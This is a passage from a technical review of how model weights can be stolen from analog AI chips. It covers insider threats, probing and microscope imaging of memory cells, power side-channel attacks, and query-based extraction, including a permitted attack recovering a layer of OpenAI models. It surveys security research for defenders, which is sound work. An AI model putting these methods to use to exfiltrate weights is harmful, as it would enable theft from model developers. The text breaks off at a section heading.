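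Device binding protects less against insiders. A training recipe is harder to guard than a weights file because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, it can exist in code, documents and the memories of its developers. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Their study includes 38 attack methods from the earlier work and adds six for stealing know-how, such as drawing information out of staff in conversation, approaching former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted were most worried about human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people.

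An insider may not know who they are helping. RAND explains that a foreign agency can pose as someone else and adapt its story to an employee's beliefs. For example, an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might give documents to what looks like a transparency campaign.

Stolen know-how is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them. For an analog model, the buyer would also need suitable chips and the equipment to program and measure them. These requirements rule out most amateurs but not a rival chip company, which is probably the most likely buyer.

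As their main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A developer of analog models could keep the training data from the people who calibrate the chips, and the calibration tables from those who have the weights. But they warn that researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and on-chip training increases this need because the engineers who adjust the learning have to understand the hardware's errors. In a small company, the same few people may do both jobs.

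Some insiders also work with the chip itself. They may have the test equipment that programs its cells, permission to use it after hours, and a plausible reason to take the chip out of the room. Even if the company has deleted every weight file, an engineer with that access can try to measure the weights directly.

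## Reading the stored values from the chip

Many digital AI chips load their weights from a separate memory when the model runs. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) explains that a thief can put a probe on the connection between the two and record the weights as they pass. The thief may therefore not need to read the memory cells. This method fails on an analog chip because the weights stay in the array that multiplies by them.

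The weights are stored unencrypted in the analog array. Huang and colleagues note that the cells compute with whatever conductances they hold, so encrypted weights would give wrong answers. Decrypting them first would mean reading out every weight and multiplying digitally, which defeats the purpose of the hardware. The cells also keep their values when the power is off. Anyone who has the chip and can measure its conductances can therefore recover the weights.

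### Probing and imaging the cells

The most obvious method is to touch the circuit with microscopic needles. This can work for a few wires, but a crossbar's cells are packed so densely that, as Huang and colleagues note, it is hard to probe one without damaging its neighbours. The wiring above the cells also gets in the way. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) examines a chip with five metal layers and 0.25-micrometre features, which are coarse by today's standards. Reaching even that chip's internal data wires would take a probing station and a focused ion beam, a tool for cutting and rewiring circuits at microscopic scale.

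An electron microscope can read cells without touching them. Flash memory stores a value as trapped electric charge, which changes how bright a cell looks in the image. Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods used this effect to tell zeros from ones in *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM*. A related paper, *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy*, describes grinding into the chip from the back until only a thin layer of oxide covers the charge. It also shows that software could automate imaging a whole memory.

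Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, read the data from a broken 16-kilobyte chip taken from the airbag controller of a crashed van. A power surge had burned out several of the chip's connections and melted part of the silicon a few hundred micrometres from the memory cells. They first practised on blank chips of the same type, filling two with known data to find out where the chip stores each bit. They then imaged the damaged chip and recovered all 131,072 bits. A donor controller loaded with the data produced a full crash report.

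Someone trying to steal the weights from a mass-market analog chip could practise the same way, by buying more of the chips. The case also suggests that burning out a captured chip's connections would not reliably destroy its weights.

Analog weights would be harder to read with a microscope. Courbon et al. only had to tell two levels apart, while the IBM and Micron chip uses 16, and a chip trained on its own hardware may use any value in between. Finer readings may be possible, though, because Courbon et al. could also estimate how much charge was left in a cell. Digital memory often stores extra bits for correcting errors, which help confirm that a readout is right, but analog weights have no such check. The IBM and Micron chip also uses 3D flash, which stacks cells on top of one another, so one image can't show them all.

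Larger chips are also harder to read. A chip with 76 million cells has about 580 times as many as the airbag memory, and a trillion-cell system would have more than 7 million times as many. Preparing a chip for reading leaves it unable to run, so a thief with only one chip gets one attempt.

Reading other types of memory requires other instruments. In *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories*, Tisha and Guin (2025) survey memories that are built into chips and keep their contents without power. They suggest that a microscope with a fine conducting tip could read phase-change cells once an attacker removes the layers above them, and that microscopes that detect differences in capacitance or resistance could read ferroelectric memory. They cite no case of anyone using these methods to read a neural network's weights.

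### Using the chip's own reader

Tapping the circuit that checks the cells as the chip writes them is usually easier than measuring the cells directly. A thief can probe a few wires instead of millions of cells, and the readings are already digital. Huang and colleagues explain that this circuit typically has a finer converter than multiplication needs.

An ordinary crossbar can also measure its own cells. In the two-by-two example from the introduction, a thief can apply 0.2 V to row 1 and nothing to row 2. The columns then carry 2 and 8 µA, and dividing by 0.2 V gives the conductances of the top two cells, 10 and 40 µS. The 4-bit converter limits the precision. If the second cell is actually 43 µS, its column carries 8.6 µA, the converter reads 9, and the thief calculates 45 µS. A finer converter would avoid most of that error.

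There are several ways to reach these circuits:

- The board's ordinary connections may be enough. Commercial analog chips come on boards with standard computer connectors, and Zou, Du and Kvatinsky (2022), in *Review of security techniques for memristor computing systems*, warn that a thief could exploit these or the chip's own ports.
- Many chips have a factory test mode, which may respond to a particular voltage on one pin. Skorobogatov and Vertal say that an outsider often has to work out the design of the whole chip before using it, which is slow and expensive. An insider may have the manual.
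- Some chips have test points on the silicon itself, usually under a protective coating that a laser cutter or ion beam can open.
- Someone at the factory can record the readings while the chip is being programmed. This is the supply-chain risk that Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson (2023), in *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis*, describe for chips made of memristors, which are memory cells whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to them. The thief then never has to touch the finished product.

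A manufacturer can disable or lock the reader after programming, but locks can fail. Tisha and Guin cite work on digital flash by Schink and colleagues, who used a well-timed electrical disturbance to stop a chip from erasing its memory at startup. An attacker could then extract the data that the erasure was supposed to protect.

### How long a readout takes

Suppose a model occupies a trillion cells and reading one takes 100 nanoseconds. These numbers are only illustrative, since no such chip exists. A single reader would need

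10¹² × 100 ns = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

At 100 nanoseconds per read, 1,000 readers working at once would take 100 seconds to read the stored values. That speed is plausible, since one read of an array takes about 146 nanoseconds in the simulated design of Huang and colleagues, with most of that time spent in the converter. At 146 nanoseconds per read, a single reader would take about 40 hours.

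Smaller chips take far less time, and repeated readings take more:

| | One reader | 1,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million cells, read once | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 trillion cells, read once | 28 hours | 100 seconds |
| 1 trillion cells, read 100 times each | 116 days | 2.8 hours |

When the chip has many readers, transferring the readings off it takes longer than making them. A trillion one-byte readings make a terabyte, which takes about 17 minutes to transfer at a gigabyte per second. A thief who has captured the device can wait that long.

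How often the thief has to read each cell depends on how much precision the copy needs. If the manufacturer wrote one of 16 evenly spaced values into each cell, the thief can round each reading to the nearest value. This recovers the programmed weight exactly as long as the total error stays below about 3% of the range. A chip that learned its own weights has no fixed values to round to, so every reading error stays in the copy. The copy may still be acceptable, since 1% noise in the weights lowered accuracy by only about one point in the language-model simulations described earlier.

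Averaging reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of readings. Averaging a hundred readings cuts a 5% random error to 0.5%, but it doesn't reduce an error that is the same every time, such as a converter offset.

Repeated read pulses can also gradually shift a memristor's stored value, as both Zou and colleagues and Lillis and colleagues describe. Restoring it requires writing back the original weight, which a thief doesn't have at the start. The thief could first read every value once, quickly and roughly, then use that record to detect and correct later shifts.

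Drift also makes slow readouts less accurate. With one reader, the readout would take 116 days, so the last cells would have aged almost four months longer than the first when read. The thief could reread a sample of cells at intervals, but that would correct only for the average change.

Temperature also affects the readout. *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a manufactured 32 by 32 array of resistive memory. Between 27 and 127 °C, the ratio between the array's highest and lowest conductance fell by 40%, mainly because the strongly conducting cells changed. If that fall is even across the range, a strongly conducting cell loses about 0.4% of its conductance per degree, so reading it to within 1% requires keeping the chip's temperature steady to within 2 or 3 degrees. This is easy in a laboratory but harder when the device is running under load.

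These problems make the copy less accurate or the readout slower, but none seems likely to stop a patient thief with a working reader. For the chips that exist today, the readout takes seconds before any of these problems slow it down.

### Leaving out the reader

A designer could leave out the precise read circuit by training the model on the chip. During training, a circuit can raise or lower each cell's conductance according to the error in the output, without measuring the conductance itself. An attacker then has no high-resolution converter to tap and no factory programming stage to record.

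This makes theft harder, but if the chip has a converter at the end of each column, a thief who can control a layer's rows can still switch them on one at a time and read the cells through those converters. The chip would hide its individual layers only if analog signals passed directly from one layer to the next, as they could in a chip like POLYN's, which has no converters. The thief would then have to probe between layers, image the cells, or work backwards from the final outputs.

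If a chip has no reader for its stored values, an engineer can't find a cell that has drifted by comparing it with its intended value, and so can't rewrite that cell. The engineer sees only that the chip's answers are getting worse. The owner also can't make a backup by reading the cells.

Test inputs can partly replace the reader. Lillis and colleagues describe a method by Chen and Chakrabarty in which the owner trains the network to give known answers to specially marked inputs. If cells become faulty, the network will probably get some of these answers wrong. These errors reveal the damage without exposing any weights, but they may not show which cells to repair. The owner would probably have to retrain the chip, and would therefore need to keep the training data, which a thief could also steal.

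A chip could also erase itself when it detects tampering. Lillis and colleagues give the example of an encryption chip that wipes its data when a sensor detects an unusual current caused by a laser. A false alarm on that chip may erase only a replaceable key, but on an analog chip that holds the only copy of a model, it would destroy the model. Lillis and colleagues also describe detecting and resisting probes on memristor chips as a relatively open problem.

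### Assumed and demonstrated attacks

Reading weights from a captured analog chip is less well established as a threat than much of the literature suggests. Huang and colleagues assumed that a thief could read the cells and did no probing themselves. Zou and colleagues wrote only that Huang's paper had "claimed" this was possible. A year later, Lillis and colleagues cited the same paper as describing a micro-probing attack that would let a thief steal an entire model.

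Later papers often assume that an attacker can read the stored weights. *SNNGX* (2024), which proposes an encryption scheme for chips with resistive memory, assumes attackers can "simply read the memory" even with the power off. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) likewise proposes defences against the extraction of weights from compromised hardware, and tests them in simulation. Assuming a capable attacker is sensible when designing a defence, but it isn't evidence that anyone has carried out the attack.

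*Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) proposes another way to read the cells. A thief moves a laser across the array in small, overlapping steps, records how the column currents change, and calculates the conductances from those changes. The thief must be able to measure the currents but doesn't need to control the inputs. Part of the physics has experimental support. Tisha and Guin report that Petryk and colleagues used laser pulses to flip bits in real resistive memory cells. However, flipping a bit is much easier than measuring an analog value, and that experiment did not recover a model.

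*Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to June 2026 on the security of brain-inspired and in-memory hardware. It separates simulated attacks from those tested on physical devices, and many of the attacks on analog arrays are simulations. There appears to be no published case of an attacker reading all the weights from a manufactured analog AI chip.

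This gap doesn't show that such chips are safe, since few analog chips have so far held a model worth stealing. Manufacturers already measure individual cells whenever they program a chip by write-and-check, and researchers have used electron microscopes to recover the complete contents of digital memories. An attack through a built-in reader mostly requires access to a circuit that already works, so it will probably succeed long before anyone images a large analog array cell by cell.

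## Recovering weights from power consumption

A thief who can't open the chip or reach its test circuits can still measure the current it draws. Power consumption is a side channel, a physical effect that leaks information about what a device is doing. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) traces such attacks to the 1990s, when researchers used them to recover secret keys from smart cards. Neural network weights are a more recent target, and most of the work on them concerns digital chips.

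### Why the converter leaks

Digital circuits use most of their power when bits change, because each change charges or discharges a small capacitance. Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues (2025), in *TraceFormer*, give the standard formula:

P = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the fraction of transistors that switch in each cycle, C is the capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the switching frequency. Changing a four-bit register from 0000 to 1111 flips four bits, while changing it to 0001 flips only one, so the first change uses more power. Someone measuring the power learns roughly how many bits flipped, but not which ones.

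An analog array draws a current that depends on its weights, even though it multiplies with very little switching. In the two-by-two example from the introduction, applying 0.2 V to row 1 alone drives current through cells of 10 and 40 µS and uses 0.2² × 50 = 2 microwatts. But two cells of 25 µS would use the same power, so the total doesn't reveal either weight.

The converter at the end of the column is a better target because it does switch. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, put the converters' share of total power at over 80%, so they dominate what an attacker measures. The link between a converter's result and its power use depends on the design:

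- A successive-approximation converter narrows down the result by switching capacitors one after another, and the energy this takes depends on the number it arrives at.
- An integrate-and-fire converter collects current on a capacitor until the voltage reaches a threshold, then emits a pulse and starts again. A larger current produces more pulses.
- An oscillator-based converter turns its input into a frequency and counts the oscillations, so a larger input makes its circuits switch more often.

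### Isolating one weight

In normal use, every active row contributes to a column's current, so the converter's power consumption reflects only the sum. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues propose switching on one row at a time, as a thief would when reading the cells through the chip's own converters. In their attack, however, the thief doesn't see the converters' output and has to infer it from the power they consume.

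Suppose the chip in the example has an oscillator-based converter that runs at 100 MHz with no input and speeds up by 10 MHz for every microampere. With only row 1 on, column 1 carries 2 µA and column 2 carries 8 µA. The oscillator runs at 120 MHz for column 1 and 180 MHz for column 2, so by the formula above it uses 1.5 times as much power for column 2. The thief works backwards from power to frequency, then to current, and then to the conductances of the two cells.

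Device binding does not stop this attack, because the converter responds to the current that a cell actually passes. The thief therefore recovers the effective weights, which a good copy needs. The readings also include the converter's offset. If the converter can register small offsets near zero, measuring with every row off would help separate the offset from the weights.

A single cell's current may be too small to measure well because designers size each converter for a whole column. If an 8-bit converter has to cover the combined maximum current of 128 cells, its 256 levels leave only two for each cell. A thief might get around this by leaving some other rows on, so that the total is close to the boundary between two levels, and checking whether one more row pushes it across. That would take many more measurements.

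### Finding the network's structure

A thief who wants to calculate weights from power traces (recordings of power use over time) first needs to know how many layers the network has and how large they are. In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2022), Wang, Meng and colleagues showed in simulation how to learn both. They spread LeNet over 23 tiles, each with a 128 by 128 array of resistive memory and four converters. Their attacker knew the hardware, controlled the inputs and could measure each tile's power separately, but knew nothing about the network.

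Tiles that start at the same moment belong to the same layer. The time the converters spend working shows how many columns are in use. Each converter needed 16 conversions to read a full tile, but in one layer some tiles took only 12, which meant that they used 96 of their 128 columns. Each output took four columns, and there were three full tiles for every partly filled one, so the layer had

(3 × 128 + 96) / 4 = 120 outputs.

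Wang and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to recover LeNet's complete structure, but none of its weights. With 2 milliwatts of noise, they could still count the columns when they sampled the power 10 billion times a second, but not when they sampled it 500 million times a second.

An attacker may not need to be near the chip. Sorrentino and colleagues describe MERCURY, a remote attack that recovered the structure of networks from voltage fluctuations with an error rate below 1%. They tested it on a digital Nvidia accelerator running on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other circuits. Keeping the structure secret offers little protection, since many products use published network designs.

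### Attempts to recover the weights

Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues at the University of Virginia tried to recover the weights themselves. They simulated a 65-nanometre analog chip running a small digit-recognition network with about 41,000 weights. The chip's converters work at the same time, so their power signals overlap. To separate the signals, the attack uses a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that someone in the supply chain hides in the chip before it is finished. An image containing a particular pixel pattern activates the Trojan, which diverts current away from all the converters except one. The attacker then switches on one cell at a time and compares the power trace with a library of reference traces.

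They report recovering over 90% of the weights. The recovery rate depended on the precision of the converters. For one type of ferroelectric memory, the attack recovered only 64.1% of the weights at first, but 97.1% after they gave the converters two more bits. Some cells passed too little current to trigger a pulse, so they gave those weights the minimum value. With 5-bit converters, the copies' accuracy still differed from the original's by less than 2.65% in the worst case.

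The attack relies heavily on the Trojan, which an accomplice at the design firm or factory would have to insert. The Trojan adds 0.28% to 0.87% to the chip's area, according to the team's presentation slides. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues say the attack would probably be harder without it.

*Analog CiM Security Analysis* (Goudzwaard, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes an attack that needs no Trojan. It recovered all 128 weights from a crossbar of 32 rows and 4 columns with oscillator-based converters. Each weight was −1, 0 or 1. The attack first estimates how many weights of each value a row contains, then applies different patterns to the crossbar to work out which weight is where. The thesis is under embargo until December 2026 and its public abstract mentions no manufactured chip, so the crossbar may have been simulated. Three values are also much easier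 to tell apart than the 16 levels in the IBM and Micron chip.

Siyadatzadeh and colleagues used real power measurements, but not a real analog array. They built the digital half of an oscillator-based converter on an FPGA, and a small microcontroller board supplied the pulses that would normally come from the oscillator. They recorded 100 power traces for each of the 256 possible outputs of the 8-bit converter and trained a neural network to identify the output from a trace. On new traces, the network was 93% accurate, compared with 64% to 84% for five other kinds of network. It remained accurate when they changed the supply voltage and clock speed.

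The experiment contained no stored weights, so the row-by-row isolation remains a proposal. It is unclear whether the 93% refers to complete outputs or to single bits, which the network predicts separately. If it refers to bits, and the errors are independent, only about 56% (0.93⁸) of the 8-bit outputs would be entirely correct. Repeated measurements would correct only random errors.

The Virginia attack, which used a Trojan, targeted the numerical values of weights in an analog tile two years before Siyadatzadeh and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so. It may not have been the first, since *PowerGAN* (2023), which describes another power attack on in-memory chips, cites a 2022 conference paper called *A method for reverse engineering neural network parameters from compute-in-memory accelerators*. The Virginia team claims only that theirs was the first supply-chain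 attack to leak weights from this kind of chip, and that claim seems sound.

Digital in-memory chips have also proved vulnerable. They store each weight as ordinary bits and add the products in a branching circuit called an adder tree. In *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024) used power traces to group the weights by how many ones each contains. They then compared the traces with those of known weights to distinguish weights in the same group, such as 0011 and 0101. This recovered every weight in a 40-nanometre design. An analog array can't leak this way because it adds currents in a wire and has no adder tree.

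### Measurements on a manufactured chip

Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, measured a real analog chip made in a 28-nanometre process. The chip uses charge on capacitors to multiply a 256 by 32 matrix, but it stores the weights as 6-bit numbers in ordinary digital memory, so a model on it is not device-bound.

Wilhelmstätter and colleagues tried to recover the inputs to the first layer of an image-recognition network. They ran the layer on a brain scan and measured the current in two supply lines, with a 10-ohm resistor in each. The chip processes one bit of each input value at a time, and they used the highest current in each step to estimate how many of the bits in that step were ones. They then combined the eight steps for each position to get the brightness of a pixel.

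The reconstructed scans clearly showed the main structures of the original. Their similarity to the original was 0.68 for one supply line and 0.71 for the other, where 1 means identical. Even a reconstruction from exact counts of the 1s would have scored 0.92.

Recovering the weights would be much harder. In each step the chip calculates 256 × 160 = 40,960 one-bit products, and the supply current reflects all of them together. That total is enough to estimate a pixel's brightness, but a thief would have to separate it into individual contributions to get the weights. The experiment does show that the current drawn by a real analog chip depends measurably on its data.

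Wilhelmstätter and colleagues describe this as the first power analysis measured on a manufactured analog in-memory chip. Their claim is consistent with the earlier attacks, which used simulations or an FPGA. Sorrentino and colleagues consider power leakage a credible concern for these chips but call the strength of the evidence uncertain. They write that measurements on manufactured chips under realistic noise, temperature and workloads "remain limited". No one appears to have published a case of recovering a model's weights from the power use of a manufactured analog chip.

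### Attacking larger models

Measuring the power takes longer than reading the cells directly. Each trace in the TraceFormer experiment had 1,024 samples, taken at 105 million a second, so one conversion took about 10 microseconds to record. At that speed, with one measuring instrument and one cell per trace, recording alone would take:

| Number of weights | One trace per weight | 100 traces per weight |
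|---|---|---|
| 11 million (the network on the IBM and Micron chip) | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 billion | 2.7 hours | 11 days |
| 1 trillion | 113 days | 31 years |

More instruments would shorten these times, and so would faster converters. For a small chip, recording time is clearly not what stops the attack.

Parallel converters are a bigger problem for the thief. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues assume a single converter that handles the columns in turn, but each of Wang and colleagues' tiles has four, and a large chip would have thousands. If four converters share a supply line and run at once, the thief sees only the sum of their signals, and even a perfect measurement of that sum wouldn't show which weight belongs to which column. Wang and colleagues suggest holding an electromagnetic probe over one tile at a time, since a tile can be about half a millimetre wide. Separating the converters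 within a tile would need a finer probe or a way to turn the others off, as the Virginia Trojan does.

The thief also has to control the inputs to every layer. An image with one bright pixel may activate a single row in the first layer, but later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones. A thief who can drive each array separately, perhaps through a test mode, can isolate weights anywhere in the network. A thief limited to the chip's normal input has to recover the first layer, use it to calculate the inputs to the second, and continue layer by layer.

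Qaiss and colleagues studied how this layer-by-layer approach scales on digital models. Their simulated attacker guesses a weight, predicts the power use for many inputs, and keeps the guess that best matches the traces. They gave this attacker perfect measurements without any noise. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover a key from AES, a standard encryption method. Copying a neural network well enough to match its accuracy took far more:

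- 5,000 traces for a network with eight layers
- 20,000 for VGG-11, which has 11 layers
- more than 200,000 for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers as they count them

The number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights made little difference. One reason is that the data become less varied in deeper layers, so different guesses lead to similar predicted power use. Mistakes also carry over, because each prediction relies on the weights already recovered. Using real photographs as inputs helped, since random inputs produced less variety in the deeper layers. Recovering every weight exactly was harder, and 150,000 traces were not enough even for the eight-layer network.

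With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) describes an older attack that needed 100,000 traces to recover nine whole-number weights from a digital array.

These numbers don't transfer directly to analog chips. Some of the difficulty came from rounding in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, which analog arrays don't use. But mistakes would also carry over from layer to layer in an analog network, and the network's own noise would add to them. Power analysis therefore looks plausible for stealing a small network, or a large one whose arrays the thief can drive directly, but very difficult for a deep network that accepts only ordinary inputs.

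### Differences between chips

Device variation may hinder this attack, largely independently of the weights, because the attacker may have to train a program like TraceFormer on a different chip from the target. Training requires power traces together with the converter outputs that produced them. If the attacker can see those outputs on the target chip, they can read the weights directly from them without the power traces. The attack is therefore most useful when the target's outputs are hidden, which rules out training on the target itself.

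No two chips have identical converters, so the same output may produce a slightly different trace on a second chip. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues tested different voltages and clock speeds but reported no test on a second board. The Virginia team allowed for manufacturing differences when building their library of reference traces, but only in simulation. A thief could train the program on several purchased chips so that it works despite their differences. This is easy for a mass-market product but probably impossible for a one-off research machine.

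### What it costs to hide the signal

The simplest defences make the power use less informative. Wang and colleagues suggest starting the tiles at random times and running extra conversions on partly filled tiles, so that all tiles seem equally busy. These measures would hide the network's structure but slow the chip or increase its power use. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues point out that converters with only four or eight levels would prevent the recovery of most weights, but they would also severely limit the networks the chip could run.

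Goudzwaard tested two circuits designed to protect the converters. One keeps the current constant whatever the result, which worked but used significantly more energy. The other uses the random differences between memristors to imitate the current of other results. It used much less energy than the first, but Goudzwaard still called for more efficient designs. For digital in-memory chips, *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs, one that is smaller and faster and another that protects better against advanced attacks.

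The defence with the lowest published power overhead comes from *ARMOR-IMC* (Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi, 2026). They simulated an analog chip that recognizes handwritten digits and found that its average power varied from 4.60 to 4.68 watts depending on the digit. Evening out the total by adding a fixed amount of power for each input removed over 96% of the variation. They rejected this method because it left a repeatable pattern that an attacker could find by averaging, and because it required knowing each input's power use in advance. Instead, they added a random 0.2 to 0.4 watts to every run, which raised power use by about 6.5%.

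They didn't test this defence against an actual attack, and averaging may defeat it too. Random values spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4 watts have a standard deviation of about 0.058 watts. Averaging 100 runs of the same input reduces that to 0.006 watts, well below the gap of about 0.07 watts between the digits with the lowest and highest average power. The random power would therefore slow an attacker who can repeat inputs freely, but probably not by much.

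Restricting the inputs might work better and would use almost no power. If the finished chip cannot activate rows individually, the thief loses the easiest way to isolate a weight. But the manufacturer would lose the same access, as it would by leaving out the reader.

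## Working out parameters from questions and answers

Every answer the model gives depends on its weights. With enough answers to well-chosen questions, a paying user can sometimes calculate those weights, even though they can't measure the chip's power use or switch on its rows.

### One equation per question

Take a model that multiplies each of three inputs by a weight and adds the results. A user who wants the three weights asks three questions:

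| Inputs | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 7 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 4 |

Each weight contributes to exactly two of the answers, so the answers add up to twice the sum of the weights. The answers total 12, so the weights sum to 12 / 2 = 6. The answer 7 includes every weight except the third, so the third weight is 6 − 7 = −1. In the same way, the first weight is 6 − 1 = 5 and the second is 6 − 4 = 2.

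In general, n questions determine n weights, as long as the user can't predict any of the answers from the others. Asking about the inputs 1, 2, 1 would reveal nothing new, because they are the sum of the first two rows, so the answer has to be 7 + 1 = 8.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on commercial prediction services. Many of these services offered logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The formula also works backwards, so anyone who sees the probability can calculate the sum. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, and d + 1 questions are enough to find them all. On Amazon's service, copying a model that recognizes handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. (They attacked only models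 they had trained themselves.)

Returning less information made the attack harder but did not stop it. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect, and rounding to two or three weakened the attack. When the service returned only the most likely class, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Networks with hidden layers

In a network with several layers, the weights of one layer multiply the results of the layer before, so the equations no longer have a simple solution. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted a copy until its answers fitted the original's. With 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. But this method can produce parameters that don't exactly match the original's.

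A more exact method uses the shape of ReLU, a common function that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a network with one input x, one hidden neuron and the output

3 × max(0, 2x − 4)

The output stays at zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each unit of x. A user who tries many values of x will find this kink and measure the slope after it. However, the network 2 × max(0, 3x − 6) has the same kink and slope, so the user cannot tell the two networks apart by asking questions, even though their weights differ.

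Two such networks are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every input. A functionally equivalent network is the most an attacker can get from answers alone, and it's enough to run a perfect copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2019) calculates that extracting a network with one hidden layer takes a number of queries roughly proportional to its number of weights. Without other information, no attack can do much better, because each weight is an unknown.

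*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to more layers. The attacker searches along a line of inputs for a kink, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The change in slope at the kink, measured separately for each input coordinate, gives the ratios between one neuron's weights. The attacker still has to work out which side of the kink the neuron is active on. After recovering the first layer, the attacker works through the rest one at a time, as in power analysis.

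*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters in about 3 million queries and less than an hour. But the time needed to work out the active sides grew exponentially with the number of neurons. The inventors of a faster method in 2024 reported recovering a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. However, they assumed that the attacker already knew every weight except for its sign. In practice, attacks kept failing after the third hidden layer.

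Liu and colleagues were the first to recover most of an eight-layer network from its answers alone, though each layer had only eight neurons. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the attack took about 300 million queries and less than two hours on a desktop processor. On about three-quarters of inputs, the copy's output was within 0.003% of the original's. The attack failed at the seventh layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer.

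Deeper networks take many more queries to extract. The eight-layer network has about 6,800 parameters, roughly a fifteenth as many as the network from 2020, but extracting it took 100 times as many queries. The attack also needs conditions that few services offer. The attacker must know the network's architecture, be free to submit any numbers as input, and see the raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about 16 digits.

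### One layer of a commercial language model

Chatbots don't meet these conditions. Their inputs are words, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount, and they contain components that the ReLU attacks can't handle. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore attacks only the last layer.

This layer takes a list of h numbers from the rest of the model, where h is the model's width, and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they all come from the same h numbers. So after about h different prompts, every new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones, like the wasted question in the three-weight example. The number of prompts it takes to reach this point reveals the width. The same lists also reveal the layer's weights, except for an unknown mixing that the previous layer could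 undo.

OpenAI gave permission for the attack on these models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 (under 20 million queries) |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 (under 40 million queries) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

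OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did not extract the layers of the two larger models, and they saw no obvious way to reach a second layer in any of the models.

The attack relied on two features of OpenAI's service, which showed users the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could push four tokens at a time into the top five, compare their scores with that of a fixed fifth token, and repeat this until the whole vocabulary was covered. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

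One defence the paper suggests is to forbid using both features in the same request, since combining them makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the probabilities completely would not be enough, because an attacker can adjust a token's score until the model just begins to choose it. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score.

### Attacks and defences since 2025

Newer attacks on small networks rely on fewer favourable conditions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) considers attackers who don't know how the network is built, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) covers services that return only a class label.

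The first defence designed specifically against these attacks, TraintoDefend, appeared in 2025. It trains neurons to have similar weights, which should make their kinks hard to separate. Existing attacks did not break it within a 48-hour limit. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the kinks were often still separate and that the old attack was sorting its measurements badly. With a better sorting rule, recovery of the protected layer rose from 0% to 100% on six small digit-recognition networks.

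Wu, Liu and colleagues also describe how Noman and colleagues overcame rounded outputs. Rounding hides the tiny differences that the original attack measures, so Noman's group compared inputs that were further apart. This should also help against an analog chip, where noise hides small differences.

### Recovering a chip's effective weights

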